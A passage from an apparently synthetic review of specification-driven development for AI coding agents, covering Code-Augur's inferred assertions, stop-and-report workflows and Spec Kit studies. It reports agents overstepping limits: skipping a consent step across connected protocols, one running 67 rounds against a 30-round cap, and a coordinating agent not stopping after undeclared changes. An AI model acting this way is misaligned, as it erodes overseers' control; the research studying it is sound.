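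Some requirements don't belong to any one component. Zheng and Zhang modelled five combinations of protocols connected by shared software, and 20 of the 21 security properties they checked failed. For example, if one protocol requires a user's consent for an action and another doesn't, connecting them lets an agent skip the consent step, even if the software follows both specifications. The researchers have not yet published tests of these failures on real systems.

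### Record rules that exist only in old code

The caching rule missing from Cloudflare's replacement for Next.js is an example of a requirement that may exist only in old code. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, present a system that infers unwritten rules and records them in the source code. It works in four steps:

1. An AI agent reads the project and writes down what an attacker can control and what the program must protect.
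2. The agent examines part of the code. If that part looks safe, the agent writes the reason as an *assertion*, a line that reports a failure if the stated condition is false.
3. A *fuzzer*, a program that generates huge numbers of unusual inputs, tries to make the assertion fail.
4. If the fuzzer succeeds, the agent decides whether it has found a security flaw or the assertion was too strict. It rewrites assertions that were too strict.

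The researchers give an example from gpsd, which reads data from satellite-navigation receivers. Many parts of gpsd relied on the number of visible satellites never exceeding 184, the size of the list that held them. But more than ten drivers copied the satellite count from incoming data without checking it. The developers first protected only one of the functions that relied on this limit. Code-Augur's assertion stated the limit as a general rule, so it also applied to the functions that were still exposed.

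Code-Augur found 117 bugs across two sets of open-source projects and Claude Code found 80, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failed assertions led directly to 45 of the 117. The cost of an audit averaged $45 with Code-Augur and $16 with Claude Code. Code-Augur also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. These results show that inferred rules help to find bugs, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether a coding agent would preserve the rules when rewriting a program.

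### Say what to do when a requirement cannot be met

An agent that can't satisfy a requirement needs an alternative to skipping it, such as reporting the problem. OpenAI's coding agent did this more often after receiving extra instructions, and Cloudflare's engineers did it when they used the README to explain their departure from the OAuth standard.

Abdo and Brom built such reporting into a workflow for Claude Code. An agent receives one task and a list of files it may change. It must stop if it is in doubt, and it must record any problem it notices without fixing it. A coordinating agent compares the project's files before and after each group of tasks, and must stop work if it finds a change that no task had declared.

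In Abdo and Brom's nine pieces of work, the coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped only four times, which shows that an agent may not apply a stopping rule. Most of the 11 came from the researchers' own requests during the work or from the computing environment, so they don't show an agent regularly exceeding its task. Abdo and Brom ran all the work themselves and had no comparison group. They also cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which an agent continued for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30 that was stated only in its prompt.

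### What specification-driven tools have achieved

*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes three tools that turn such advice into a routine. With GitHub's Spec Kit, a model expands a short request into a specification, then a technical plan, a list of tasks, and finally code, and people review each stage. Amazon's Kiro follows a similar sequence. Tessl treats the specification as the lasting product and regenerates the code from it. According to *From Prompt to Process* (2026), Spec Kit's main weakness is that it depends on how well the agent interprets the documents.

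There is little evidence that these tools improve security. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added checks to each stage of a workflow based on Spec Kit and compared 128 runs with and without them. The checks raised a language model's rating of the results by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Both versions used specifications, so the comparison doesn't show what writing a specification contributed.

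In *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (2026), Dhuri puts 15 security principles in a document that governs the whole project. Dhuri reports that this reduced detected weaknesses in a banking application from 11 to three, but the test involved one developer, one model and one project. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a four-month trial of Spec Kit in three web teams, which was meant as a demonstration, not a controlled experiment.

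Most practitioners who spoke to Agarwal and colleagues found agents more reliable when they worked from specifications, but they couldn't separate this benefit from the improvement in models over the same period. One team wrote on Reddit after months of use, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." In a controlled study by Garg, which Dhuri summarises, telling the model to reason before coding produced much of the same gain on easy tasks as giving it a specification. This suggests that reasoning before coding may explain some of the benefit.

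### Objections and replies

The first practical objection is that **a longer specification may lower compliance**. Abdo and Brom cite a benchmark in which the best system followed 70.1% of individual instructions but satisfied every scored instruction in only 19.0% of tasks. Dhuri cites researchers at ETH Zurich who found that instruction files generally didn't help agents complete tasks and raised costs by more than 20%. Dhuri argues that such files mostly describe how a team works, not what must be true of the code. However, Dhuri's text contained only about a dozen rules, so its success doesn't show how to present a standard with hundreds. Another answer to the objection is to give the agent only the requirements for its current task, as Farinha did.

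Strict rules can also break working functions, as Farinha's experiments showed. Dhuri's 267-word text requires a client to supply an idempotency key with any request it may repeat, much like the rule behind Codex's failures in the rules-file experiment. The text may therefore have broken some working functions while reducing repeat-request mistakes from 32 to two, but the study did not measure this. However, in the experiment on chip components, asking for working code first and security second recovered most of the lost function.

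When specifications are written for machines, people may not read them. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed users of specification tools and found that most read their specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the public projects, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. Technical detail gives people more to read. Most tool makers advise keeping it out of specifications, but 77.6% of the files contained some, often because users thought the agent needed it.

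An AI reviewer can share some of the reading. In four projects run by Abdo and Brom, a reviewing agent found a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of the 20 documents it reviewed. Plain-English versions of formal conditions, like those in AutoCedar, could also make the reading easier for people. Some practitioners found that reading an agent's draft exposed decisions they had not yet made.

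Finally, some requirements become known only through use, so nobody can specify them in advance. Four months after the first repair to gpsd, its developers learned that a legitimate receiver could report more than 184 satellites, and raised the limit to 230. Code-Augur had inferred a useful rule but the wrong limit. Supporters of specifications reply that a written rule is easier to correct than an assumption spread through the code. But somebody has to keep the specification up to date, and 81.5% of the specification files that Agarwal and colleagues examined had only one recorded change. Agents may not compensate for outdated specifications. Abdo and Brom describe 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which an outdated instruction file conflicted with the existing code. Without a correction, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.
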